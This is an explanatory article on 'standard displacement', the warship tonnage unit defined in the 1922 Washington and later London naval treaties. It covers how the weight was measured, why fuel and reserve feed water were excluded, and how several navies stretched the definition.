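# Standard displacement: the tonnage unit of the Washington and London naval treaties

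## Warship displacement and the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Standard displacement is a measure of a warship's weight. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy created it in the naval treaty they signed at Washington on 6 February 1922, and the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 used the same measure. It covers a ship complete, manned and equipped for war, but without fuel or reserve feed water, the fresh water that replaces what the boilers lose. Governments used it to limit the size of individual warships and whole fleets. Each navy calculated the figures for its own ships and sent them to the others.

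### How much a ship weighs

Displacement is the weight of a ship, and the name comes from the usual way of finding it. By Archimedes' principle, a floating ship pushes aside water that weighs as much as the ship does. The volume of that water can be worked out from the hull's shape and how deep it sits, and multiplying the volume by the water's density gives the ship's weight. In practice an officer reads the draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) from marks at the bow, amidships and at the stern, averages the readings and looks up the corresponding volume in a table for that hull. On merchant ships the method is accurate to about half a per cent, which would mean an error of 175 tons on a ship of 35,000 tons. A designer can also calculate displacement by adding up the weights of everything that goes into the ship.

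The ton in the naval treaties is the long ton of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. It is slightly heavier than the metric ton, so 35,000 tons in the treaty text equals 35,560 metric tons. It is a unit of weight, unlike the "gross tonnage" of merchant shipping, which measures enclosed volume.

A ship displaces less water as it uses up fuel, provisions and ammunition, so a displacement figure means little unless one knows what was aboard. The Military Sealift Command, which runs the US Navy's transports, lists a light displacement, which excludes cargo, fuel and stores, and a loaded displacement, which includes them. The difference between the two is the weight the ship can carry.

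Before 1922 each navy had its own convention for stating a warship's displacement. American officials used normal displacement, which the Navy Department's *Ships' Data, U.S. Naval Vessels* (1929) defines as the weight of the ship ready for sea with all its ammunition but only two-thirds of its stores and fuel. The British quoted legend displacement, a design figure that included a fixed part of the fuel. Full-load displacement, the largest of the common measures, is the ship's weight with all fuel, water, stores and ammunition aboard.

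The American battleship Maryland could honestly be rated at 31,500 tons, 32,600 tons or well above 35,000 tons, depending on the measure used. The Navy Department's *Ships' Data, U.S. Naval Vessels* (1935) gives its standard displacement as 31,500 tons at a mean draught of 29 feet 8 inches, with each further 101 tons of load sinking the hull by about an inch. The list of ships attached to the 1922 treaty gives 32,600 tons, the ship's older American rating. The extra 1,100 tons correspond to about 11 inches of draught, though not all of that need be fuel and stores, since the navy altered its ships in the years between. At the heaviest load in the 1935 tables, which the department called emergency displacement, the ship drew 35 feet 6 inches. That is 70 inches deeper than in the standard condition, which implies about 7,000 more tons, or a total of roughly 38,500. This estimate is on the high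 side because the draught figure includes anything that projected below the hull.

The British battlecruiser Hood, the largest warship in the treaty's lists at 41,200 tons, illustrates legend displacement. A hobbyist's forum post (Bob, *hms hood*) quotes Parkes's *British Battleships* for the same figure at legend draught in 1920, and for 45,300 tons at deep load. The online reference Navypedia gives 42,670 and 46,680 tons. Neither source is first-hand, and their figures differ by about 1,400 tons, but in both the ship is about 4,000 tons heavier at deep load.

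### Why the negotiators limited tons

When the Washington conference opened on 12 November 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large building programmes under way or planned, and all three wanted to save money. According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), the navy was the largest single item in both the Japanese and American budgets. The chairman, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, wanted a programme with specific numbers. He reminded the delegates that the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced nothing on armaments except resolutions asking governments to study the question.

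Hughes gave his figures in tons. In the speech printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, he said his naval experts had advised him that the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) "may fairly be taken to measure the relative strength of navies". He argued that smaller craft should be kept in reasonable proportion to the capital ships, so measuring the capital ships would be enough to compare whole navies.

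Displacement was a sensible measure because a heavier ship can carry more or larger guns, thicker armour and more powerful engines, and it costs more to build. Tonnage therefore roughly tracks size, cost and fighting power. Diplomats could also add it up across each fleet and set the totals in a ratio, which they could not do with armour or speed. Battleships suited tonnage limits because they were few, enormous and slow to build. The American proposal left out naval aircraft on the ground that commercial aircraft were too easy to convert to military use.

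The powers at Washington limited gun calibre as well as tonnage, because two ships of equal displacement can carry very different armament. They capped guns at 16 inches for capital ships and 8 inches for new warships of other types. Tonnage totals also did not account for the age of ships. A press cable of December 1921, Papers Past's *Capital Ships*, reported 582,050 tons for Britain and 525,850 for the United States, but said observers considered the two totals equal in value because the British ships were less modern. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, an American naval officer later argued that Britain would be ahead by practically one capital ship. He compared the totals the two fleets would reach once their new ships were complete, 558,950 tons for Britain and 525,850 for the United States. His subtraction and the observers' point about age are both correct, but tonnage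 totals could not show which mattered more.

### Individual limits and aggregate ceilings

The treaties set individual limits on the displacement of each ship and aggregate ceilings on the combined displacement of all of a state's ships, or all its ships of one type.

Each covers a weakness in the other. With only an aggregate ceiling, a navy could put its allowance into a few giants and make every rival's ship obsolete. With only an individual limit, it could build as many ships of the permitted size as it could pay for. For capital ships and aircraft carriers the Washington negotiators imposed both. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets the individual limit for a capital ship at 35,000 tons and for a carrier at 27,000, with permission for each power to build two carriers of up to 33,000 within its total. The aggregate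 ceilings, in tons of standard displacement, were these:

| Power | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Dividing each country's total capital-ship tonnage by the limit per ship gives the fleet size the negotiators had in mind. At 35,000 tons each, 525,000 tons allows fifteen capital ships, 315,000 allows nine and 175,000 allows five. Japan's allowance is three-fifths of the American one for both capital ships and carriers, while France and Italy received a larger fraction of the American allowance for carriers than for capital ships.

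The capital-ship ceilings applied to replacement tonnage, meaning the fleets that would exist once new ships had replaced the old. Until then, each power kept the ships the treaty named and scrapped the rest, so Britain could hold more than 525,000 tons for years without breaking the agreement. Only vessels completed later had to be rated by the new definition. The listed ships kept their old national ratings, so the totals that people compared in 1922 mixed several ways of measuring displacement.

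The powers agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Britain could build two new ships immediately, and France and Italy could start new tonnage from 1927. The 35,000-ton limit was a constraint from the start. The Spectator (1921) pointed out that it was less than the Hood's displacement. One of the two new British ships was the Nelson, commissioned in 1927. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS Nelson (1925); Warship; Battleship*, the Nelson's designers accepted a lower speed and confined the armour to the vital areas to stay within the limit.

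The limits on cruisers were looser. No warship other than a capital ship or carrier could exceed 10,000 tons, and a new ship that did so, or that carried guns above 8 inches, counted as a capital ship. But the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Hughes had proposed limits of 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, with 90,000, 90,000 and 54,000 tons of submarines. The French accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships but refused to apply the same proportion to smaller craft. Any of the five powers could therefore build as many 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns as it could afford.

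Compliance rested on declarations, and the treaty contains no right of inspection. For each new capital ship or carrier, the builder had to tell the other powers the standard displacement, the length and beam at the waterline and the mean draught, once when it laid the keel and again on completion. The treaty allowed the powers to add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. A footnote in the American handbook of 1935 shows how a reported displacement could affect whether a ship appeared to meet this limit. By 1935 the modernized battleship New Mexico stood at 33,400 tons, and the Navy Department now reported that its standard displacement before the work had been 30,800 tons, "and not 30,000 tons as previously reported". The correction reduced the ship's calculated gain from 3,400 tons to 2,600, though the comparison with the limit is rough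 because the allowance covered protection only. The correction may have been sound, but the other powers had no right under the treaty to check it.

### From Geneva to the second London treaty

American, British and Japanese delegates met at the next conference, in Geneva in 1927, mainly to extend the Washington ceilings to smaller ships. They failed to agree, though Fanning argues that their work helped prepare the agreement that followed three years later.

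That agreement was the London treaty of 1930. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extends the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy. The three largest naval powers also agreed to dispose of nine more capital ships, five from Britain, three from the United States and one from Japan, though each could keep one of its ships, partly disarmed, for training. The treaty limited each submarine to 2,000 tons, with a few larger ones allowed, and each destroyer to 1,850 tons. For the first time, the same three powers also accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The American limit for cruisers was 323,500 tons.

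Both treaties were due to run until 31 December 1936. The Washington treaty would have continued past that date unless one of the powers gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936.

Germany was outside this system. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its battleships to 10,000 tons, but the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, an exchange of notes, in effect replaced that limit. The agreement fixed the German fleet at 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies, with a higher allowance for submarines. Unlike earlier aggregate ceilings, this one would rise whenever the British total did.

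Japan walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without it that March. The treaty dropped the limits on each navy's total tonnage but kept those on individual ships. Still measured in standard displacement, these were 35,000 tons for a capital ship, 23,000 for a carrier, 8,000 for a new cruiser and 2,000 for a submarine. From the start of 1937, a signatory could have as many ships as it liked, provided that each was within the limit for its type and that it gave the other signatories advance notice of what it meant to build. In June 1938, after Japan had declined to say how large its new battleships were, the three governments raised the capital-ship limit to 45,000 tons.

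## What standard displacement counted, and why fuel and reserve feed water were left out

The 1922 treaty defines standard displacement in one sentence, among the definitions at the end of its technical rules. The definition, printed in full in Foreign Relations of the United States, starts with a ship that is "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". "Complete" means that the ship's weight can't be quoted while it still lacks some of its guns or armour. "Fully manned" adds the crew, and a thousand men at 154 pounds each weigh about 69 tons before their kit. "Engined" adds the boilers, turbines and shafts.

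The negotiators also counted the loads a ship carried. "All armament and ammunition" covers shells and torpedoes as well as the weapons that fire them. "Equipment, outfit" covers things such as anchors, boats and furniture. The definition also includes "provisions and fresh water for crew". Miscellaneous stores and implements "of every description" cover the rest, from rope to spare parts.

These loads counted if the navy "intended" them "to be carried in war", so it could not reduce a ship's standard displacement by leaving half the shells ashore in peacetime. But the definition lists kinds of load without giving quantities, and each navy decided how many shells or weeks of food it meant to carry. In 1931 a British MP asked whether every signatory counted its full war stores. The Admiralty replied that it had no reason to suppose otherwise, according to Hansard (1931), the record of debates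 in the British Parliament.

The definition ends by excluding fuel and reserve feed water. It excludes only the reserve portion of the feed water, so on a plain reading the water already in the boilers and pipes counts as part of a ship ready for sea.

No ship was ever at sea in this condition, because a warship with a full crew and a wartime load of shells but no fuel could not leave harbour. Naval constructors therefore had to calculate the figure, either by adding up the weights of everything on the list or by taking the ship's actual displacement, subtracting the fuel and reserve feed water aboard, and adding any missing stores. The draught that each builder reported to the other powers was also calculated. On a battleship like the Maryland, 3,000 tons of fuel would make the actual draught about 30 inches greater than the reported one.

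### The argument about range

How much fuel a warship needs depends on where its navy expects to fight. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the American delegates in 1921 objected to the obvious course of counting some fraction of each ship's fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, because their ships had to cross the Pacific. If fuel counted toward the limit, an American ship would have to give up guns and armour to carry it, and would be weaker than an Italian ship of the same tonnage built for short Mediterranean voyages.

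The account makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin. The Naval Gazing article appeared almost a century after the conference and cites no document on this point. Firm evidence would be a statement in the papers of the delegations' naval advisers or in the minutes of the conference's committee on limitation of armament. The U.S. Naval War College (1921) published the minutes for 21 committee meetings. The treaty gives no reasons for the exclusion. New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), set out the tonnage limits for his country's parliament in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* without mentioning fuel.

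There is better evidence that the American navy worried about range in general. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation*, describes the views of the General Board, the senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy. They regarded Hawaii, Guam, the Philippines and the Panama Canal as vital for supplying the battle fleet on its way to the western Pacific, and they opposed any limit on bases there. The diplomats overruled them and, to win Japan's consent to the tonnage ratio, promised in Article XIX of the treaty to leave American bases and fortifications in the Philippines and Guam as they were. A fleet that could not count on better bases along its route had more need to carry its own fuel. The Board was still worried about range in 1927, when it opposed splitting cruisers into two classes because the United States might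 then have to build smaller ships with a shorter steaming radius.

British officers had less reason to share the worry because Britain had the bases to refuel its cruisers. Hall (1982) writes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that the argument that a power without overseas bases needed larger cruisers had little appeal in Britain, whose navy ran 3,000-ton cruisers over very long distances.

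American officers therefore had a motive for leaving fuel out, but this does not show that the motive decided the wording, and other explanations are possible. The American and British measures included different amounts of fuel, so excluding it meant that neither side had to adopt the other's convention. It also let every navy build a bigger ship for the same stated tonnage, which all five admiralties could welcome.

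Convenience may also have played a part. To count a fraction of the fuel, the powers would have had to agree on a full load for every ship, and a navy could have declared a small one while building large tanks. But ammunition and stores posed the same difficulty, and the negotiators counted those in full. The argument about range does explain why they treated fuel differently from shells. It is the most likely of these explanations, though the case for it rests on inference.

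### Two cruisers under a 10,000-ton limit

Suppose two navies each build a cruiser to a limit of 10,000 tons. One ship must cross the Pacific and carries 3,000 tons of oil, while the other stays in the Mediterranean and carries 1,200. If two-thirds of the fuel counted toward the limit, as in American normal displacement, the Pacific ship would have 8,000 tons left for its hull, engines, guns, armour and everything else, and the Mediterranean ship would have 9,200. Under the treaty rule, which excludes fuel, both have the full 10,000.

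The table shows how many tons would have been left for everything except fuel if the negotiators had counted all, two-thirds, half or none of the fuel. It does not account for reserve feed water.

| Share of fuel counted | Ship with 3,000 tons of oil | Ship with 1,200 tons of oil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,000 | 8,800 | 1,800 |
| Two-thirds | 8,000 | 9,200 | 1,200 |
| Half | 8,500 | 9,400 | 900 |
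| None (the treaty rule) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The handicap in the last column is the 1,800-ton difference in the fuel the two ships carry, multiplied by the share of fuel counted. Counting no fuel is the only way to remove the handicap for every pair of ships.

Even so, a longer range left less weight for guns and armour. With full tanks, the Pacific ship weighs 13,000 tons and the Mediterranean ship 11,200. The extra 1,800 tons of oil takes up roughly 1,900 cubic metres, so the Pacific ship needs a larger hull to hold the oil and support its weight. A larger hull takes more steel, and the armour may have to cover more of it. The ship also needs more powerful engines to reach the same speed at the greater weight. All of that counts toward the 10,000 tons. If each extra 100 tons of oil required 10 tons of extra structure and machinery (an assumed figure), the Pacific ship would have 180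 tons less for guns and armour than the Mediterranean ship. Under the two-thirds rule, it would have 1,380 tons less. Naval Gazing also concludes, without the arithmetic, that the American ship would still be weaker, but by much less.

Leaving out fuel and reserve feed water made the limit fairer, but it also meant that the limit controlled less of a ship's real size. Two cruisers could have the same standard displacement and differ by 1,800 tons when they put to sea. Designers also had less reason to fit fuel-efficient engines, since they could get the same range by carrying more oil, which added little to standard displacement.

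### Reserve feed water

Most large warships of the period ran on steam. Their boilers turned fresh water into steam to drive the turbines, and condensers turned the steam back into water for the boilers. Some was lost along the way, and the crew replaced it from reserve tanks or by distilling sea water. The longer a ship steamed, the more water it lost, so travelling further took more feed water as well as more fuel. Counting reserve feed water would therefore have created the same handicap as counting fuel, though a smaller one.

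The negotiators did not apply this reasoning to food and drinking water, which they counted even though both also have to last the voyage. The effect on a long-range ship was modest, at least for food. A thousand men eating 5 pounds a day would eat 134 tons in 60 days, compared with the thousands of tons of oil in the example.

### Old ships, old ratings

Ships already completed kept their old ratings under each country's "national system of measurement", so the five powers could sign without first recalculating the 70 capital ships on their lists. The only adjustment was for navies that used metric tons, whose figures were converted to long tons. The French total of 221,170 metric tons therefore counted as about 217,700 tons under the treaty.

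Official publications followed the exception for years. Hansard (1929) records that in March 1929 the MP Sir Cyril Cobb asked whether the Admiralty would use standard displacement for every ship in the Navy List, its official register. He assumed that the change would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of pre-war ships. Lieutenant-Colonel Headlam, answering for the Admiralty, said the method could be applied to all types of ship. He quoted the treaty's exception and explained that the list therefore gave standard displacement only for ships completed since 1922.

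### Why the British total went up

Cobb's assumption was reasonable, because legend displacement included some fuel, so a change to standard displacement should lower the figure. But British delegates had already announced a total that contradicted it. Braisted writes that at the Geneva conference of 1927 they revealed that their capital ships came to about 604,000 tons, because they had measured them in legend tons instead of standard tons.

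The 1922 treaty gives 580,450 tons for the 22 capital ships that Britain could keep at first, and 558,950 for the 20 that would remain once two new battleships had replaced four old ones. The Geneva figure of 604,000 tons is higher by about 23,500 or about 45,000 tons, depending on which of these fleets it covered, and Braisted does not specify. Either way, it was unwelcome to the Americans, who had meant to establish equality in capital ships and had just learned that the British wanted at least seventy cruisers. Compared with the 525,850 tons that the treaty allowed the United States after its own replacements, the Geneva figure made the ratio about 5.7 to 5.

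The gap would probably have been wider if both totals had been in standard tons. The American total still used the old national ratings, and at least some of those ships were lighter in standard tons. The Maryland, for example, was 1,100 tons lighter.

A change of measure that leaves out fuel cannot by itself explain a rise. The likely cause appears in an answer about four British cruisers of the Hawkins class, which the First Lord of the Admiralty, A. V. Alexander, gave in Hansard. The Navy List showed these ships at 9,750 tons, the figure from their design in 1915. Alexander said the corresponding standard displacement would be about 9,000 tons. But builders and dockyards had modified the ships and added to them, during construction and in service, and their standard displacements were now as follows:

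| Ship | Standard displacement (tons) | Above the 9,000-ton equivalent of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Effingham | 9,770 | 770 |
| Hawkins | 9,800 | 800 |
| Frobisher | 9,860 | 860 |
| Vindictive | 9,996 | 996 |

The new measure lowered each ship's figure by about 750 tons, but the added weight raised it by more than that. All four ships were therefore heavier in standard tons, even without fuel, than their old ratings. Those ratings were on a different basis and also out of date, since they recorded what designers had expected a ship to weigh before construction.

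If the same thing happened with battleships, it would explain the Geneva figure. The treaty kept the old British ratings but allowed the ships to grow. It permitted 3,000 tons of extra protection on any ship, and a special clause let Britain finish the armour changes it had begun on the battlecruiser Renown. The rise at Geneva averages about 1,100 tons per ship over 22 ships. If the figure covered the later fleet, with the two new battleships at 35,000 tons each, the other 18 ships had gained an average of 2,500 tons. The real additions must have been larger, because they also had to make up for the fuel that was no longer counted.

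On the higher estimate, protection added under the treaty would hardly account for all the weight, so some of it must have been there before 1922 or have come from other changes. The requirement to count full war stores may also have contributed. Braisted gives no breakdown by ship, so this explanation is based on the four cruisers and the treaty's terms.

The British had followed the treaty, which required them to keep the old ratings. But the totals the Americans accepted in 1922 understated the British fleet's tonnage, as measured by the standard both sides had just agreed to use for new ships.

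Naval Gazing traces the 10,000-ton cruiser limit to the Hawkins class. The original Hawkins design had a standard displacement of only about 9,000 tons, so a navy building to the limit could build a ship about 1,000 tons heavier than the designers of 1915 had planned.

At London in 1930, the powers dropped the distinction between old and new ships. Under the treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the displacement of every naval combatant vessel is measured in the standard condition.

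### A separate definition for submarines

When the powers limited submarines to 2,000 tons at London in 1930, they had to specify which displacement they meant. A submarine displaces more under water than on the surface because its crew floods ballast tanks to dive. Hall gives 500 to 1,000 tons on the surface for a typical First World War boat in European waters, and about half as much again submerged, so the same boat could be counted as 1,000 tons or 1,500.

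They chose surface displacement, without the water in parts of the hull that are not watertight. The rest of the definition follows the one for surface ships, with a longer list of exclusions:

| Load | Surface ship | Submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Crew, weapons, ammunition, food and stores | Counted | Counted |
| Fuel | Left out | Left out |
| Drinking water | Counted | Left out |
| Reserve feed water | Left out | Left out, with all other fresh water |
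| Lubricating oil | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Ballast water | Not mentioned | Left out |

The same treaty therefore measured a submarine's tonnage slightly differently from a destroyer's. The submarine rule was more generous, since it left out drinking water and lubricating oil as well as fuel.

According to Hansard (1930), this definition dated from a meeting at Geneva in August 1929, before the London conference. The MP Joseph Kenworthy asked for the submarine tonnage of the five powers and of the rest of the world, all calculated by one method. The Admiralty could use the new definition for the five powers, but for the other navies it had only the displacements in the Navy List, which totalled 80,504 tons.

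The second London treaty, signed in 1936, kept both definitions. Its definition for surface ships repeats the 1922 wording almost exactly and also excludes fuel and reserve feed water. The Allies used the definition again in 1947, after the naval treaties had ended, in an annex to the peace treaty with Italy. The National Library of New Zealand holds the 1936 and 1947 texts.

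## Where the definition left room for different readings

The definition gave no quantities for crew weight, ammunition, food or stores, and the treaties of 1930 and 1936 added none. Two navies could therefore apply it honestly to identical ships and report different tonnages.

### The Admiralty's answers of January 1931

Commander Bellairs, a British MP, tried to find out whether the signatories used the same quantities. On 29 January 1931 he received written answers to four questions about the British allowances and what the Admiralty knew of everyone else's. Hansard (1931) records these replies:

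| Load | British allowance | Allowance in other navies |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 320 pounds for each man and his belongings | Admiralty did not know |
| Ammunition | The "usual standard number of rounds" for each calibre | Admiralty did not know the number of rounds or their weight |
| Provisions and fresh water | Enough for the intended service, judged by experience; the period varied slightly by type of ship | Admiralty did not know the period |
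| Miscellaneous stores | Full war equipment | Admiralty had no reason to think anyone counted less |

The only figure in the answers is the 320 pounds. Nine years after the treaty, the Admiralty could not tell Parliament whether Japan or Italy included the same load in its declared tonnage as Britain did. Naval intelligence may have known more than ministers would say in public, but the signatories had evidently not agreed on common allowances.

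Bellairs also asked whether the treaty required a ship's magazines to be full. The Admiralty described only its own practice of designing magazines to hold the standard number of rounds. A British ship with a standard load therefore had full magazines, but a navy that built larger magazines had to decide whether to count the standard load or a full one.

The phrase "intended to be carried in war" comes at the end of the definition's list, so it could apply to every item or only to the miscellaneous stores just before it. Bellairs took it to mean all the stores a ship had room for. A navy could equally take it to mean the stores it planned to issue, and the evidence of its plans would be in its own orders, which the other powers had no right to see.

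### How a navy reached its figure

A new ship's designers produced the first figure for its displacement. They estimated the weight of the hull, armour, machinery, guns and equipment from drawings and the recorded weights of earlier ships, then added the crew, stores and a margin for mistakes and late additions. A treaty limit made this margin harder to choose, because the finished ship might be illegal if the margin was too small, and the navy gave up armour or guns it was entitled to if it was too large. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* describes the British battleships Nelson and Rodney as the first warships whose designers faced a hard limit of this kind.

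During construction, the shipyard weighed material as it went aboard and compared the running total with the estimate. Steel plates could come from the mill slightly thicker than ordered, and over thousands of plates the excess used up the margin.

Once the ship was afloat and nearly complete, the yard could check its total weight from the draught, correcting for fuel, tools, workmen and anything still missing. The yard also had to measure the water's density, because fresh water is about 2.5 per cent lighter than sea water. Assuming sea water in a freshwater dock would overstate a 10,000-ton ship's displacement by about 250 tons.

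The yard usually took these readings along with an inclining test, which measures stability. Workers move a known weight across the deck and use a pendulum to see how far the ship heels. The result is the metacentric height, a measure of how strongly the ship resists heeling:

metacentric height = (weight moved × distance moved) ÷ (displacement × tangent of the angle of heel)

Moving 30 tons through 40 feet on a 10,000-ton ship with a metacentric height of 4 feet heels it by 1.7 degrees, which shifts the end of a 20-foot pendulum by about 7 inches. Constructors used the ship's displacement to calculate its stability from this heel, so an error in the weight produced an error in the stability. They therefore needed an accurate weight for their own use, whatever figure their government declared.

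Checking a ship's displacement by its draught was accurate to within some tens of tons. An inch of draught on the American cruiser Astoria corresponded to 61 tons, according to the Navy Department's 1935 handbook. Disagreement about what to count toward standard displacement could easily make a larger difference.

### Which figure the other powers received

The 1922 treaty required two declarations of a ship's standard displacement, one when the keel was laid and one on completion. The 1930 treaty extended this rule to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and gave the builder a month to report each time. The first figure could only be a design estimate. In the 1935 handbook, all ten American cruisers still under construction are listed at 10,000 tons, marked "Estimated, as designed".

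The second figure described the ship as completed, but it did not always come from weighing that particular ship. The handbook lists six cruisers of the Northampton design at between 9,050 and 9,300 tons. Their draughts differ by up to 4 inches, which at 63 tons to the inch matches the difference in weight, so the department evidently worked out separate figures. But it lists all ten cruisers of the older Omaha design at 7,050 tons with a draught of 13 feet 6 inches, although they came from three shipyards and carried from ten to twelve 6-inch guns. The department seems to have used one calculation for the whole class.

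The reporting rules of 1922 and 1930 applied only until a ship was completed, so a navy that later added anti-aircraft guns or a catapult to a cruiser did not have to report a new figure. The 10,000-ton rule barred the powers from acquiring or constructing a heavier cruiser, but it was unclear whether this covered a ship that passed the limit in service. The British cruiser Vindictive, which had gained almost 1,000 tons over its design, was within 4 tons of the limit.

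### The Lexington and Saratoga

The treaty did regulate later growth for capital ships and carriers, and the United States used that rule to build two carriers above the limit. Each power could convert unfinished capital ships into its two permitted 33,000-ton carriers. The American navy chose the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga, but its designers expected each conversion to displace nearly 36,000 tons. Halving the engine power would have saved the excess weight but reduced speed by about 7 knots, which the navy would not accept.

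A preliminary plan on the naval history site Shipscribe, drawn twelve days after the treaty was signed, gives the converted ship a normal displacement of 38,830 tons and a treaty displacement of exactly 33,000. Fuel explains most of the 5,830-ton difference. The finished ships could hold 6,688 tons of oil, and normal displacement included two-thirds of the fuel, which would be about 4,460 tons. The remaining 1,370 tons or so may have included reserve feed water and some of the protection.

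The US Navy justified the excess with the clause on reconstruction. In the treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the clause begins "No retained capital ships or aircraft-carriers shall be reconstructed", then allows up to 3,000 tons to be added to "existing tonnage" for protection against air and submarine attack. The navy applied this allowance to the two carriers while they were still being built, so each could weigh 36,000 tons and count as 33,000.

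The wording counts against the American position. "Retained", "reconstructed" and "existing" all suggest a finished ship that goes back to the dockyard, and an increase requires an earlier weight. The best argument for that position is that the navy could have completed the carriers at 33,000 tons without the extra protection, then brought them back and added it legally, so building it in from the start produced the same ships for less money. But this assumes that a working carrier was possible at 33,000 tons, and according to Naval Gazing it was not.

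The other powers did not challenge the American reading, which the navy disclosed in a handbook sold to the public for 60 cents. The handbook lists both ships at 33,000 tons, with a footnote explaining that this figure excludes the weight allowed for protection. The listed draught of 24 feet 2 inches apparently excludes it too. The Saratoga drew 30 feet 5 inches at a deep load of 43,055 tons. At 136 tons to the inch, a draught 75 inches shallower corresponds to about 32,900 tons, close to the listed figure.

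The allowance also affected how many other carriers the United States could build. According to a history of American carriers on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Lexington and Saratoga counted as 66,000 tons, which left 69,000 for new ships. Had they counted at their real weight of 72,000 tons, 63,000 would have been left. By 1935 the navy had committed 54,300 tons to three more carriers, the Ranger, Yorktown and Enterprise. That left 14,700 tons for the next one, enough for a second Ranger. Without the allowance, the navy would have had 8,700.

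### Shells left out of the count

American designers stretched the definition in a different way with the battleship North Carolina, which they began planning in 1935. According to Naval Gazing's *The North Carolina Class* (2019), American battleships traditionally carried 100 rounds for each heavy gun and another 100 for the ship. For the twelve 14-inch guns then planned, that meant 1,300 rounds. To save weight, the designers first dropped the extra 100 and later cut the total to 900, or 75 per gun. But they kept space for the shells they had cut so that the ship could take them aboard in wartime.

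A 14-inch shell weighed about 1,500 pounds, so leaving out 400 of them saved roughly 270 tons, not counting propellant. The saving was less than 1 per cent of a 35,000-ton ship, but the reading is hard to defend. The definition includes all ammunition, and if its words about war apply to the whole list, it covers shells for which the navy had reserved space in time of war. The navy could have replied that 900 rounds was its real war load and the rest an emergency reserve. A reader commenting on the same blog says the Americans did something similar with half the ammunition space in a class of cruisers, but names neither the class nor a source.

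### Water as protection

The Nelson and Rodney had layered spaces inside the hull to absorb torpedo explosions. The outer space was empty, and the crew could flood the one behind it with water, which slowed fragments and spread the force of the blast. According to Naval Gazing, filling these spaces added 2,870 tons, made the ship sit 23 inches deeper and reduced its speed by about a third of a knot. The British left the water out of standard displacement on the ground that it was not part of the normal load. The blog also says, without citing a document, that the British tried to hide this from the other powers, most of which noticed anyway.

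The Nelson's standard displacement on completion was about 33,300 tons, within the 35,000-ton limit. Counting the water would have raised it to about 36,200 tons, 1,200 over the limit.

The definition excludes only fuel and reserve feed water, which suggests that any other liquid needed to make the ship ready for war should count. When the powers wanted to exempt ballast water in submarines in 1930, they did so explicitly. In favour of the British reading, the definition lists no water except the crew's, and the ship could go to sea with the protective spaces dry. According to NavWeaps, many navies filled their protective layers with fuel oil and replaced it with sea water as they burned it. Because the treaty excluded fuel, those navies got the same protection without using any of their tonnage. The text slightly favours counting the water, but doing so would have penalized the British for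 using water where others used oil.

### One cruiser, two figures

Smaller choices can also add up. Suppose two navies calculate the standard displacement of the same cruiser, which is much like the Astoria and has 900 men, nine 8-inch guns and eight 5-inch guns. Both navies agree that the hull, machinery, armour, guns and fittings weigh 9,205 tons. Navy A uses the British allowance of 320 pounds per man, while Navy B allows 154 pounds for each man and 70 for his belongings. Apart from the British figure, the allowances are illustrative assumptions. An 8-inch round weighs 350 pounds with its propellant, and a 5-inch round weighs 80. The results are in tons, rounded to the nearest 5.

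| Load | Navy A's allowance | Tons | Navy B's allowance | Tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 320 pounds per man | 130 | 224 pounds per man | 90 |
| Food, at 5 pounds a day | 60 days | 120 | 30 days | 60 |
| Fresh water, at 50 pounds a day | 5 days | 100 | 2.5 days | 50 |
| 8-inch ammunition | 150 rounds per gun | 210 | 100 rounds per gun | 140 |
| 5-inch ammunition | 300 rounds per gun | 85 | 200 rounds per gun | 55 |
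| Miscellaneous stores | Larger outfit | 150 | Smaller outfit | 100 |
| Total load | | 795 | | 495 |
| Standard displacement | | 10,000 | | 9,700 |

The largest single difference is 70 tons, but the differences add up to 300 tons, or 3 per cent of the limit. If Navy B builds up to 10,000 tons by its own method, it can use that weight for an extra inch of armour over about 16,000 square feet. Across the eighteen 8-inch-gun cruisers that the 1930 treaty allowed the United States, the difference would be 5,400 tons, more than half the limit for one ship.

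Navy B has done nothing dishonest if it really sends its cruisers to war with 100 rounds per gun and a month's food. The smaller load lowers their standard displacement, but they run out of shells and supplies sooner. If Navy B declares the smaller load and plans to sail with the larger one, it has broken the rule, but its declaration would be the same in both cases.

### Interpretation and false declaration

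A declared figure is an interpretation if it follows from the ship's real weight and a reading of the definition that the navy applies and could defend from the text. It is false if the navy's own calculations contradict it whichever such reading is used. The figure for the American carriers is an interpretation, though a strained one, because the navy printed both the figure and the reason for it. The Nelson's figure is also an interpretation, because the British had a defensible argument for it, even if they preferred not to make it openly. The North Carolina's figure is closer to being false, because the space set aside for more shells is evidence that the navy meant to carry them.

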